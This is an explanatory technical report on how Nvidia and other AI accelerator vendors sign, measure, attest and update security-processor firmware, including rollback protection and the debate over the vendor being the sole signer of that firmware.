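# Who signs and updates the firmware of AI accelerator security processors

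## How a chip checks, measures and retires its firmware

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. It also contains small security processors, which check the chip's firmware at startup, hold its secret keys and produce signed reports about its state. A cloud customer can use such a report to decide whether to send confidential data to a machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware through which AI developers could show foreign governments that they are keeping an agreement. But the security processors themselves run firmware, and one company, the vendor that designs the accelerator, signs that firmware and can replace it. The vendor can therefore change the code that produces the chip's reports. A state that relies on reports from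 chips designed in another state has to consider how the vendor, or anyone who can give the vendor orders, could use that ability.

### Firmware, hashes, signatures and fuses

Firmware is software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off (US standards agency NIST, *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, 2018). NIST's draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) estimated that one computer system may have tens or hundreds of small controllers with programmable firmware, and named graphics processors among the highly privileged devices.

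A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-384, a common choice in security processors, returns 384 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify an exact file, but it doesn't show what the file does.

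A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The signer computes the signature from the secret key and a hash of the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed those exact bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless. It stays valid indefinitely unless the signer adds an expiry date.

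A fuse is a bit on the chip that a programming current can set once and no later command can reset. Fuses take up space, so designers reserve them for short values that must never change or may change in only one direction.

### Permission and record

When a chip starts, it uses these tools for secure boot and measurement, which people often confuse. In secure boot, code that is already running checks the signature of the next piece of firmware before starting it, and stops the start-up if the check fails. In measurement, the running code keeps a record of what ran by computing the hash of the next piece and storing it where later code cannot overwrite it. It then starts the piece whatever the hash is.

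If a vendor signs firmware that it should not have signed, by mistake or under pressure, secure boot lets the firmware run because the signature is valid. Measurement does not stop it either, but the stored hash differs from the hash of every earlier release, so anyone who can read the record and has a list of the earlier hashes can notice the difference. A chip with measurement but no secure boot would run an attacker's firmware and only record its hash. Designers usually combine secure boot and measurement.

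### A chain of three stages

*Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open specification for the security processor inside data-centre chips, describes a three-stage start-up. The chip first runs the boot ROM, which nobody can alter after manufacture. The boot ROM starts a small program called the first mutable code, which is the first firmware the chip loads from outside. That program then starts the main firmware, which does the security processor's everyday work.

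At power-on the boot ROM receives a package with both later stages in it, along with the vendor's public keys, a signed header and a table that lists the hash of each stage. The ROM then works through a series of checks:

1. It hashes the vendor's public keys and compares the result with a value that the factory burned into fuses. (The fuses hold a hash of 48 bytes because the keys themselves are long. One kind, meant to withstand quantum computers, takes up 2,592 bytes.)
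2. It reads another group of fuses to see whether the vendor has revoked the key that this package uses.
3. It checks the vendor's signature on the header. The header contains the hash of the table, so the signature covers the table as well.
4. It hashes each of the two later stages and compares the results with the table.
5. It compares the package's security version number with a counter in fuses, which is the chip's rollback protection.

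If a check fails, the firmware does not start. CHIPS Alliance also requires a signature from the machine's owner, such as a cloud company. If the chip has fuses for restricting owner keys and the owner has programmed them, the ROM accepts only that owner's keys. Otherwise, it accepts the owner key that came with the firmware package, and the chip includes the hash of that key in its measurements.

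Measurement runs along the same chain. Before the ROM starts the first loaded firmware, it hashes that firmware and folds the hash into a register by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the firmware)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its own choosing, so a later stage has no means of removing an entry. The ROM also folds in facts about the chip's configuration, such as whether debugging access is locked, whether rollback protection is switched off, and which vendor keys the fuses point to. The first loaded firmware then does the same for the main firmware before starting it.

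Each boot stage measures the next one, not itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, treats it as essential that a bootloader cannot alter what the earlier stage recorded about it. No earlier stage exists to measure the boot ROM, so outsiders have to trust the manufacturer or inspect the design.

Caliptra can swap its main firmware without a restart. Suppose versions A and C are sound but B has a flaw. One chip goes from A straight to C, and another goes from A to B to C. A record of the current firmware alone would be identical on both chips, although an attacker may have used the flaw in B to tamper with the second one. CHIPS Alliance therefore specifies two kinds of register, one for the firmware running now and one that accumulates every version since power-on. The chip also supplies a log of the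 updates. The log needs no protection of its own, because anyone can replay it through the rule above and check whether it gives the accumulated value. Version B could have altered other data in memory, but it could not have erased the evidence that it ran. That evidence is lost when the power goes off, so the registers do not record what the chip ran before its last cold start.

### Reports, verifiers and reference values

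The chip sends out the record in an attestation report, which is a list of measurements signed with a key that the chip holds. The verifier is whoever receives the report and decides whether to accept it.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) determined by experiment how this works on the H100. Nvidia has left much of that chip's security design undocumented. The chip's signed report has 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. A chain of five certificates connects the key that signed the report to an Nvidia root key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the copy on the machine, and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the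 chain. It then checks the report's signature and, finally, the measurements.

The verifier must also check that the report is recent. It sends the chip a nonce, a random number that the chip has to include in the signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that the company's verification software returns, has separate entries for the nonce, the certificates, the signature and the measurements. It also has entries for the state of secure boot and of the chip's debugging facilities. A verifier can therefore reject a chip whose debugging port is open even if its measurements match.

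To check a measurement, a verifier needs a reference value, which is the measurement it expects. In the IETF's scheme, supplying these values is a separate role, typically filled by a manufacturer. Nvidia publishes its reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier reads the identifiers of the driver and the card's start-up firmware from the report, downloads the manifests for those versions from Nvidia, checks their signatures and compares the hashes.

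This procedure lets Nvidia decide which firmware passes. The report determines which manifest the verifier fetches, so any version passes if Nvidia has published a valid manifest for it. The verifier therefore accepts any measurement in the set of values that the vendor has approved so far, and the vendor can add to that set at any time without the verifier's action or knowledge. A verifier could instead accept only a measurement that matches a hash it chose in advance (on an H100, a list of hashes). New firmware would then fail the comparison, even if the vendor had properly signed it, until the verifier adopted a new hash. The IETF allows for both rules, and a verifier may also keep a short approved set of its own.

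For an ordinary cloud customer, accepting any firmware the vendor approves is probably sensible. Security fixes arrive often, the customer trusts the vendor anyway, and with a fixed hash each fix would cause an outage or require a review. A government that doubts the vendor has more reason to fix the hash and accept the reviews. However, a fixed hash shows only that the firmware hasn't changed, and the firmware may have had a flaw or a hidden function from the start. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors may find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor that its designers have opened to inspection.

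### Why old firmware is dangerous

If a firmware signature never expires, an attacker can reinstall an old version that has a known flaw. Suppose a vendor releases version 5 of its firmware, learns that a bug in it lets attackers run arbitrary code, and fixes the bug in version 6. The signature on version 5 is still valid, so an attacker who can write to the chip's storage can put version 5 back, pass secure boot and exploit the bug without stealing the signing key. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* addresses an attacker who controls the path by which firmware reaches the chip, such as the flash memory, the recovery interface or a server from which the machine boots. The attacker may not need physical access. *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, from the open-source firmware project Trusted Firmware-M, describes a remote attacker who replaces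 the stored image with an older valid one using only software.

Rollback protection blocks this route with a counter that only goes up. Each firmware package has a security version number *v* in its signed header, so an attacker cannot change it without invalidating the signature. The chip stores a minimum *c* in fuses, and the boot ROM refuses to run any package with *v* < *c*, even if its signature is valid. Nobody can lower *c*, because a burned fuse cannot be reset. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a simple design, a "thermometer" of 255 fuses that the chip decodes into an 8-bit value. Burning another fuse raises the value by one.

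A chip has a limited number of fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires enough to count to at least 64 and expects vendors to use the feature sparingly. A vendor that raised the minimum every month would use up 64 steps in a little over five years.

*Firmware Rollback Protections*, an entry in a catalogue of defences from the American research organisation MITRE, compares two policies for raising *c*, the minimum firmware version. In the first, the boot ROM raises it automatically as soon as a newer version has loaded successfully. This immediately prevents attackers from reinstalling the old version, but it also prevents users from going back if the new one proves faulty. In the second, the chip waits for a secure message from an authorised management service. This allows time to test the new version, but the old flaw remains exploitable until the message arrives, and an attacker may try to block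 the message. An attacker who can forge an increase may do more harm, because a minimum higher than any existing firmware version leaves the device with nothing it can run.

None of this constrains the party that signs the firmware. As MITRE notes, a vendor can give old firmware a new version number and distribute it again. The ROM compares version numbers, which the signer sets, so it would not detect the reissue. Measurement helps somewhat. Caliptra measures the main firmware and its manifest, which contains the version number, so a reissued package leaves a different record from the original. A verifier that accepts only a fixed set of hashes would detect the change, but one that accepts everything the vendor approves would accept the package as an approved release.

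### The powers that a vendor usually holds

The word "control" covers several distinct powers over a chip's firmware and reports. The IETF's architecture allows any combination of roles and organisations, so different parties could in principle hold them. In practice one vendor usually holds all or most of them:

- Signing firmware. The holder of the signing key decides what the chip can run. Caliptra divides this power when it requires the owner's signature as well as the vendor's.
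- Publishing reference values. This decides which measurements count as good for every verifier that has not chosen its own.
- Certifying device keys. The vendor's certificate marks a key as belonging to a genuine chip. A vendor could also certify a key that sits in no chip at all, and reports signed with that key would pass the certificate check.
- Revoking certificates. By withdrawing a certificate the vendor can make verifiers reject reports from a sound chip, or reject a manifest that they accepted the day before.
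- Raising the minimum version. This retires old firmware permanently on each chip where it takes effect, including firmware that a verifier has examined and would like to keep. Under the automatic policy the power comes with the signing key, because the signer writes the version number. Under the other policy it belongs to whoever runs the management service.

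## How accelerator vendors sign and deliver firmware

Nvidia's three recent generations of data-centre GPUs are Ampere (which includes the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (the B200). In each, several security processors share the work of starting the chip. Nvidia has published overviews of this process but no full specification. Most of the detail comes from nova-core, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, from Nvidia's guides for data-centre operators, and from experiments on the H100. A driver is good evidence of what the host computer sends to the chip, but weaker evidence of what the chip does next, because that happens in closed firmware.

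### Four processors

Gu and colleagues describe the processors inside the H100. An Nvidia engineer added to the picture on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* On a board that has all four of the processors below, they start in this order:

| Processor | Place | Main work | Source of its firmware |
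|---|---|---|---|
| External root of trust (Microchip's CEC1736) | On the board, outside the GPU | Controls the flash memory and updates to it, and checks the FSP's firmware | Nvidia's firmware packages |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | In the GPU | Checks the first firmware that the GSP loads | Flash memory |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | In the GPU | Initialises the GPU, manages its resources and agrees encryption keys with the driver | Files that come with the driver |
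| SEC2 | In the GPU | Checks and decrypts protected commands, and wipes memory after use | Undocumented on Hopper |

The external chip and the FSP's own boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware. The engineer explains that the external chip already controls the flash and every update to it, so it makes sense for it to read and check the contents too. The external chip can also send attestation reports about itself and the flash over a management channel. This gives a verifier a second source of reports on the same board, but it may not be independent, because Nvidia also distributes the external chip's firmware.

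### Start-up on Ampere

Nvidia's Ampere chips do their security work on small microcontrollers called Falcons, including SEC2. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, Falcon firmware runs at one of three levels. Heavy-secure firmware can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature. Light-secure and non-secure firmware can access less, and a heavy-secure program normally has to load it because the host cannot load it directly.

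A separate page, the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, covers the first steps of the sequence, which runs as follows:

1. After a reset, a heavy-secure program named FWSEC runs on the GSP. It comes from the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware in flash. It checks and loads firmware for other microcontrollers before the host's driver has started.
2. The driver runs FWSEC again, this time to fence off a region of the GPU's memory that only heavy-secure firmware can enter.
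3. The driver takes a program named Booter from the host's files, writes a signature into it and tells SEC2's boot ROM where to find it.
4. SEC2 copies Booter into its own memory. The boot ROM checks the signature and lets Booter run at the heavy-secure level.
5. Booter checks the GSP's main firmware and starts it on the GSP at the light-secure level.

The host supplies the firmware files, but the boot ROM determines whether Booter runs. An operator can prevent the GSP's main firmware from starting by withholding Booter.

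Turing and Ada, the generations before and after Ampere, use the same method, according to the kernel patch *gpu: nova-core: introduce GspBootMethod* (Courbot, 2026). The patch treats the GA100, the chip inside the A100, slightly differently from other Ampere chips because it needs an extra loader to start FWSEC.

### Ampere's rollback protection in numbers

Ampere chips keep out old firmware by enforcing a minimum version recorded in fuses, and the driver uses that version to choose which signature to write into Booter. Courbot's *ga102.rs*, a file in the same driver, reads the minimum version from registers that reflect the fuses. Three engines (SEC2, the GSP and the video decoder) have 16 such registers each, and every firmware program has a number from 1 to 16 that selects its register. Nvidia can therefore retire old versions of one program without affecting the others.

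The version is the position of the highest bit that is set, counting from 1 on the right:

| Last four bits of the register | Version |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 |
| 0001 | 1 |
| 0011 | 2 |
| 0111 | 3 |
| 1111 | 4 |

A register ending in 0100 would also give 3, because the lower bits don't affect the result. Each register has 32 bits, so the count cannot exceed 32, and the limit may be lower if Nvidia put fewer fuses behind the register.

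On the firmware side, Booter comes with a version number of its own and, usually, several signatures. The Linux kernel's *booter.rs* subtracts the chip's version from Booter's and uses the result as a position in the list of signatures, starting from zero. Take a Booter with version 5 and three signatures:

| Chip's version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | The driver reports an error and stops |
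| 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | First signature |
| 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Second signature |
| 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Third signature |
| 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | No such signature, so the driver stops |
| 0 | Special case | Last signature |

The file likely carries several signatures because each one is valid for a single fuse version, which lets Nvidia ship one file for chips whose fuses differ. The FWSEC image follows the same pattern. It contains a count of signatures, a field for their versions and then the signatures. Each signature is 384 bytes long, the length of a signature under a 3,072-bit RSA key (RSA-3K).

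The boot ROM has to reject old firmware itself, because anyone who controls the host can edit an open-source driver to bypass the error in the first row and offer the ROM any signature in the file. If each signature does belong to one fuse version, the ROM only has to require the signature for the chip's current version. An attacker who brings version 5 back to a chip at version 6 has signatures for 5, 4 and 3, and would need Nvidia's signing key to make one for 6.

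These numbers may not apply to the A100, which may have a different number of registers. A 2025 revision of the Linux kernel's *hal.rs*, which determines which chips the register code applies to, lists five Ampere chips from the GA102 to the GA107 and returns an error for all others, including the A100's GA100. The two files that handle versions only read the fuses, so they don't show when Nvidia burns one or which firmware burns it.

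The driver can also pass along unsigned firmware. According to a comment in a Google-hosted copy of the code, this is typically needed only for development hardware. Some of Nvidia's development chips therefore presumably run unsigned firmware, and a verifier has to be able to tell them from production chips.

### Start-up on Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper moved the first check inside the GPU from SEC2 to the FSP and replaced Ampere's exchange between driver and chip with a single message. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the host's side of it, and Gu and colleagues observed the same steps on the H100:

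1. The FSP starts from its ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host. The driver reads a register repeatedly until the FSP has finished its own secure boot.
2. The driver places two pieces of GSP firmware in the host's memory: the first loaded firmware, or FMC, and the main firmware.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the first loaded firmware, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key, an RSA-3K signature and the location of the start-up settings.
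4. The FSP copies the first loaded firmware, checks the signature against the key and the hash, and starts the firmware if the check succeeds.
5. The first loaded firmware copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.

The host, which may be hostile, sends the public key along with the firmware. If the FSP accepted any key, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with their own key and send both. The FSP must therefore have some independent way to recognise Nvidia's key. The usual solution is the one in CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra, where the boot ROM compares a hash of the supplied key with a value stored in fuses. Nvidia probably does something similar, but the kernel documentation describes only the signature check.

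Rollback protection is harder to see on Hopper and Blackwell than on Ampere. The mailing-list thread *gpu: nova-core: Hopper/Blackwell: add FSP Chain of Trust boot* includes a June 2026 review by Courtney (2026) of a proposed patch that gives the exact layout of the message. The message contains a protocol version, a size, several memory locations and the signature material. It has no field for a firmware security version, and the driver does not choose among signatures. The signed firmware could contain a version number for the FSP to compare with fuses, but this check would not be visible in the driver code, which only forwards the file.

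### What Nvidia leaves undocumented

Nobody outside Nvidia seems able to establish which processor signs an H100's attestation report. Gu and colleagues found that a 2023 Nvidia talk attributed attestation to the FSP, while Nvidia's patents attributed it to SEC2. The engineer on the forum said that the GSP's attestation partition signs the report. The keys do not settle the question, because Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2 can read the chip's identity key, but that the key's certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM.

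They consider it unimportant for security which component signs the reports, since all the candidates lie inside the trusted part of the chip. That is fair if the attacker is the host, but the question matters more to a state that worries about the vendor, because the candidates receive their firmware by different routes. If the GSP signs the reports, the signing code may well arrive with every new driver, whereas the FSP's code sits in flash, which operators update separately.

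Accounts also differ on how Blackwell's GSP is started. In the kernel documentation and Courbot's patch, the FSP starts it without SEC2. Gu and colleagues interpret Nvidia's driver as showing that SEC2 can also start the GSP, from Blackwell onward. Both accounts may be right if the chip supports two methods.

The purpose of some of the chip's control registers is also unclear. Confidential computing, the mode in which the GPU protects a customer's data from the host, closes most of these registers to the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100 four bytes at a time. Outside confidential mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, inside it. Nvidia has not explained what all of those locations are for, and Gu and colleagues have asked it to.

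Nvidia's signing process is a larger gap than any of these. Nobody can tell from a driver where Nvidia keeps its signing keys, how many it has, or how many employees have to approve a signature.

### How an update reaches a chip

Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia typically bundles GSP firmware with driver releases, which makes the firmware easy to replace. The nova-core driver requests a file from the host whose name contains the chip and a fixed firmware version, and passes it to the GSP at start-up. Installing a new driver therefore also installs new GSP firmware, even if the operator updated the driver for an unrelated reason. Reinstalling the old driver should restore the old firmware, unless rollback protection prevents it.

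Other firmware stays on the board when the power is off. The *Version 1.1.1* release notes for Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, list separate versions for the VBIOS, the switches that connect the GPUs, the external root of trust, a management controller and a programmable logic chip. All of these belong to the tray that carries the GPUs, and Nvidia supplies one firmware package for the tray, with "prod-signed" in its file name. An inspector needs both this list and the driver version to identify the firmware a GPU runs.

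"Pushing" an update suggests that the vendor reaches into a machine and changes it. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* describes a procedure for the DGX H100 and H200 in which the operator does the work:

1. The operator downloads the package from Nvidia's support portal.
2. An administrator installs it with Nvidia's command-line tool, or over the network through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. One file can list many servers for the same update.
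3. The operator restarts the affected parts. New firmware on the GPU tray takes effect after a power cycle of the server. New firmware for the external root of trust requires the operator to cut the mains supply, either by unplugging every power supply or through a remotely controlled power strip.

For an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, somebody must also carry the package in. Nvidia can sign and offer an update but cannot install it remotely, so the site's operator decides whether and when to install it. The operator can first examine the package and record its hash. A customer who rents GPUs in a cloud does not have this choice, because the cloud company is the operator and can install firmware without any action by the customer.

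Updating the security hardware can mean temporarily lowering other defences. Dell's *PowerEdge: XE8640 GPU ERoT Update Failed* describes a failed update to the H100's external root of trust. The server had secure boot switched on, so the host operating system blocked the direct hardware access that the installer needed. Dell's remedy was to switch secure boot off.

The decision whether to install new firmware comes up often. The contents page of Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists earlier releases under numbers that appear to give the year and month. Counting the release described in Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, there were seven from September 2024 to July 2026, or one every three to four months. The July 2026 release contains no fixes for the GPU tray, so not every release affects the GPUs.

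### Pressure to update, and a bar on going back

A vendor that cannot install firmware can still give customers a reason to update it. In its *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes, Nvidia (2025) set minimum firmware versions for confidential computing with its new driver. An H100 or H200 on HGX Hopper, Nvidia's eight-GPU server board, needed at least version 1.8.0 of the board's firmware. For single-GPU use, the VBIOS had to be at least 96.00.D9 on the H100, and at least 96.00.D0 on the H20 and 96.00.5E on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Because the minimums differ by model, a treaty that named acceptable firmware would need a separate entry for each one.

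Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its confidential-computing features that Nvidia does not support downgrading HGX Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

"Not supported" is ambiguous. The boards may have burned fuses that make the hardware refuse the older firmware, or the older firmware may still run but without help from Nvidia if something goes wrong. Nvidia gives no reason for the rule in the matrix and does not mention fuses there. The firmware guide for the DGX H100 and H200 has a chapter on forcing a downgrade, so the update tools can install older versions of at least some components. Trying to install the older firmware on a spare board could settle the question.

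Operators sometimes have good reason to change firmware versions quickly. According to the release notes, HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0 raised the risk that a GPU would disappear from the server's internal connection during a power cycle, and Nvidia fixed the fault in 1.7.0. Nvidia did not support downgrading from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1, so an operator who found a similar fault in 1.8.0 would have had to wait for a newer release.

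### How an H100 reports on itself

To work out how attestation works on the H100, Gu and colleagues added code to Nvidia's open-source driver and verification tools to capture the certificates and reports passing through them. Their machine ran VBIOS 96.00.61, which is older than the minimum version Nvidia set in August 2025, so details may have changed since.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the fuses of each GPU and issues a certificate for it. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up from a secret in its fuses and measurements of certain firmware. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. If Nvidia or anyone else changes that firmware, the attestation key should change too. Gu and colleagues do not list the firmware used in the derivation.

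The verifier gets the five certificates in the chain from two places:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Attestation (for the key that signs reports) | The GPU |
| Device identity (for the key in the fuses) | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The driver |
| Model | The driver |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The verifier checks for revoked certificates by sending several requests to an Nvidia service over OCSP, a standard protocol. The reference integrity manifests come from a second Nvidia service and have their own certificate chain, which ends in a root certificate that the verifier also holds locally. The verifier rejects the GPU if any of the report's 64 records doesn't match the manifests.

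Nvidia can suspend a manifest as well as issue one. The compatibility matrix has a column for manifest status and refers to a status called CERTHOLD. The name matches "certificate hold", which the general standard for certificates defines as a revocation that the issuer can later lift.

Even after a GPU passes the checks, the driver in full confidential mode accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" bit. Nvidia's attestation software can set the bit after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand, according to the release notes. Nvidia recommends attesting the GPU before giving it any work. The GPU still works if an operator skips this step, so the checks protect only those who insist on seeing the result.

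Both services are online, so a verifier inside a sealed site cannot reach them. Manifests are signed files, so someone could carry in copies for the verifier to check there. Revocation is harder to check offline, because a stored response shows only that a certificate had not been revoked as of the day of the response. A foreign verifier could avoid this problem by staying outside the site. It would send in a nonce, receive the report and certificates, and consult Nvidia's services itself.

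### Other vendors

Even an H100 depends on more than one company's signature, because its confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which relies on Intel or AMD technology. The driver and the verifier run inside that virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes it over also undermines the GPU's protection. They add that researchers have found many flaws in both companies' technology, and that these flaws call for prompt firmware updates. A verifier that fixes the GPU's firmware but ignores the processor's would leave part of the system open to attack.

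AMD also sells accelerators under the Instinct name, Huawei sells its Ascend line, and several large cloud companies design chips for their own data centres. The details above are specific to Nvidia's products. Another design could keep all its firmware in flash, require a second signature from the machine's owner as Caliptra does, or have no counter to block old versions.

Vendors also differ in whether they operate the chips and which country they are based in. Nvidia signs firmware for an H100, but in most cases another company operates the server and decides when to install it. A cloud company that runs accelerators of its own design can be both signer and operator, in which case no separate party controls when newly signed firmware reaches the chip. With Ascend, the countries' roles are reversed because the vendor is Chinese, and the United States would be among the governments asked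 to believe reports from a rival's chips.

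## The case for the vendor as sole signer

In August 2025 Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He denied that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors (hidden ways past a device's protections) or kill switches (ways for an outsider to disable a device). He wrote the post after a Chinese regulator summoned the company, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post does not discuss who should sign firmware, but its reasoning, together with what Nvidia's engineers have said about their work, makes a serious case for letting only the chip's designer hold the signing key.

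### Who understands the firmware

A signature provides little assurance if the signer cannot judge the code, and Nvidia's firmware is hard for outsiders to judge. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), which summarises a talk by two Nvidia engineers, Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic, reports that each Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 small control cores. Nvidia has added its own extensions to the cores' instruction set and written its own secure boot, attestation and separation kernel (a minimal operating system that keeps programs apart). A foreign expert would have to learn all of this before judging whether a changed line was harmless, and until then a second signature from that expert would add delay but no assurance.

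But Nvidia is partly responsible for this difficulty. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes outside researchers' trouble to a scarcity of detailed specifications, which Nvidia could publish. Outsiders can also learn a lot without help. Nvidia's own security researchers found 18 flaws in another company's firmware for server management controllers without having the source code. A reviewer with the source code and access to the designers would start from a much better position. The argument from knowledge therefore supports having the designer write and sign the firmware, but it doesn't show that nobody else could check it.

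### Speed of repair

A vendor that is the sole signer can sign a security fix within minutes of the last test. If other parties must also approve the fix, chips stay exposed until the slowest of them does, and a party in a dispute with the vendor could withhold approval indefinitely. The approvers would also learn about the flaw before chips are patched. If one of them were a rival state, the vendor would be giving that state's intelligence services a working attack on every chip that had not yet received the fix.

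For example, an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council describes two flaws in Nvidia's Hopper boards. One, in the GPU's start-up firmware, let a customer with ordinary access to the GPU stop it from working. The other, in a management controller on the same board, let someone who already administered the server's main controller take over the management controller too. Nvidia fixed both in release 1.6.0, which also made GPUs more likely to drop off the server's internal connection. Fast repair carries risks, although a code reviewer might also have missed this fault.

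A two-week review would add fairly little to the three or four months that usually separate firmware releases for the DGX H100. The delay would matter a great deal if attackers were already using the flaw, so the case for a sole signer is strongest in emergencies.

### More keys, more targets

Nvidia compares built-in controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to hold copies of the chips' keys so that it could decrypt messages when authorized. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the scheme, and Nvidia argues that the existence of government access alone undermined users' confidence. A kill switch would carry similar risks, because anyone who stole its key could disable other people's hardware.

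Whether an additional signing key carries the same risk depends on the rule that the chip applies. Suppose that in a given year each key has a 1% chance of theft and a separate 1% chance of becoming unavailable, because its holder loses it or refuses to use it. If these events are independent, the chances are:

| Rule | Thieves can sign firmware | Nobody can sign a fix |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
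| Either of two keys is enough | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| The chip requires both keys | 0.01% | 1.99% |

Nvidia's objection applies to the middle row, where the government's key works without the vendor's. Requiring both keys makes theft much less likely to succeed, but it raises the chance that nobody can issue a repair. (The benefit would be smaller if both keys were kept in the same model of storage device, because they could share a flaw.) Nvidia's post also praises "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single weakness can compromise a system, but a signing key that one company holds alone is such a weakness.

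### The loss of customers

A vendor that signed malicious firmware would risk its whole business if its customers found out. Nvidia sells chips for hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centres in many countries, and it warns in its post that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". No outside body has to enforce this penalty, which grows with the vendor's sales.

The risk to its reputation deters a vendor from abuse only to the extent that customers can detect it. If *G* is what the vendor gains from the abuse, *L* is what it would lose on exposure, and *q* is the probability of exposure, the threat is enough only when *qL* > *G*. A vendor might keep *q* small by sending altered firmware to one customer and leaving everyone else's alone. The argument from reputation also conflicts with the argument that only the designer can understand the firmware, because if that is true,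 customers are unlikely to notice when the designer misuses it. And a company acting under a secret government order may have no choice, whatever it stands to lose.

### Keys in hardware modules

Vendors and security engineers offer several safeguards in place of outside control. The most basic is to keep signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that compute signatures internally and never release the key, so an intruder would find it hard to copy. The owner can also set a module to require approval from several employees, which makes it hard for one dishonest employee to use the key. Leaks are a real danger. In 2022, two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, both expired, reportedly leaked.

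An outsider can look up a module's certification but has to take the vendor's word that the firmware key is inside it. Nvidia does not appear to have published an account of how it stores its firmware signing keys. It has described a different set of keys, which certify the identity of devices in its switch trays. According to Nvidia's attestation guide, an internal company service holds the root key, the next key in the chain is held at headquarters, and each manufacturing facility has separate keys below those.

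The H100 passed validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, Nvidia's partner in the process. Anyone can look up the certificate, number 5446, with NIST. It covers the cryptography in the product but not how Nvidia handles its signing keys.

### Formal verification

Nvidia also uses mathematical proof to rule out certain mistakes in its security firmware. It writes some of this firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. A SPARK programmer can give each piece of code a contract that states what must be true before the code runs and what will be true afterwards. Software then tries to prove that the code meets its contract for every possible input.

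For example, a function might copy *n* bytes of firmware into a 4,096-byte buffer. Its contract would require 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 4096, and the prover would have to show that every caller respects this limit. Writing past the end of a buffer is a common way for attackers to take control of a device. If the proof succeeds, no input can make the copy do this, whereas testing can only try some of the inputs.

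AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* traces Nvidia's use of the SPARK language to a trial in late 2018. In three months, a small team converted nearly all of two programs from C. One was a root of trust for code on several other security processors, and the other handled resizing protected regions. Nvidia has since used SPARK for the checks on the overall GPU firmware image, for portions of its boot ROMs and for parts of an isolation kernel. By mid-2022, the number of developers trained in it had grown from five to over fifty. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at Nvidia, estimates that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. AdaCore sells SPARK tools and presents Nvidia as a success story, so its praise should be discounted somewhat, though the list of components is specific enough to be credible.

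SPARK proofs therefore probably cover only part of the firmware in Nvidia's accelerators. AdaCore doesn't say which GPU models contain the verified code, and its account of the conference talk refers to "selected modules". Where SPARK code calls code in another language, engineers still have to test what that code returns. Some of Nvidia's other firmware has had the kind of bug that a complete SPARK proof would rule out. One update fixed a null-pointer error in low-level firmware on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer whose name is unrelated to the SPARK language, according to BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform*.

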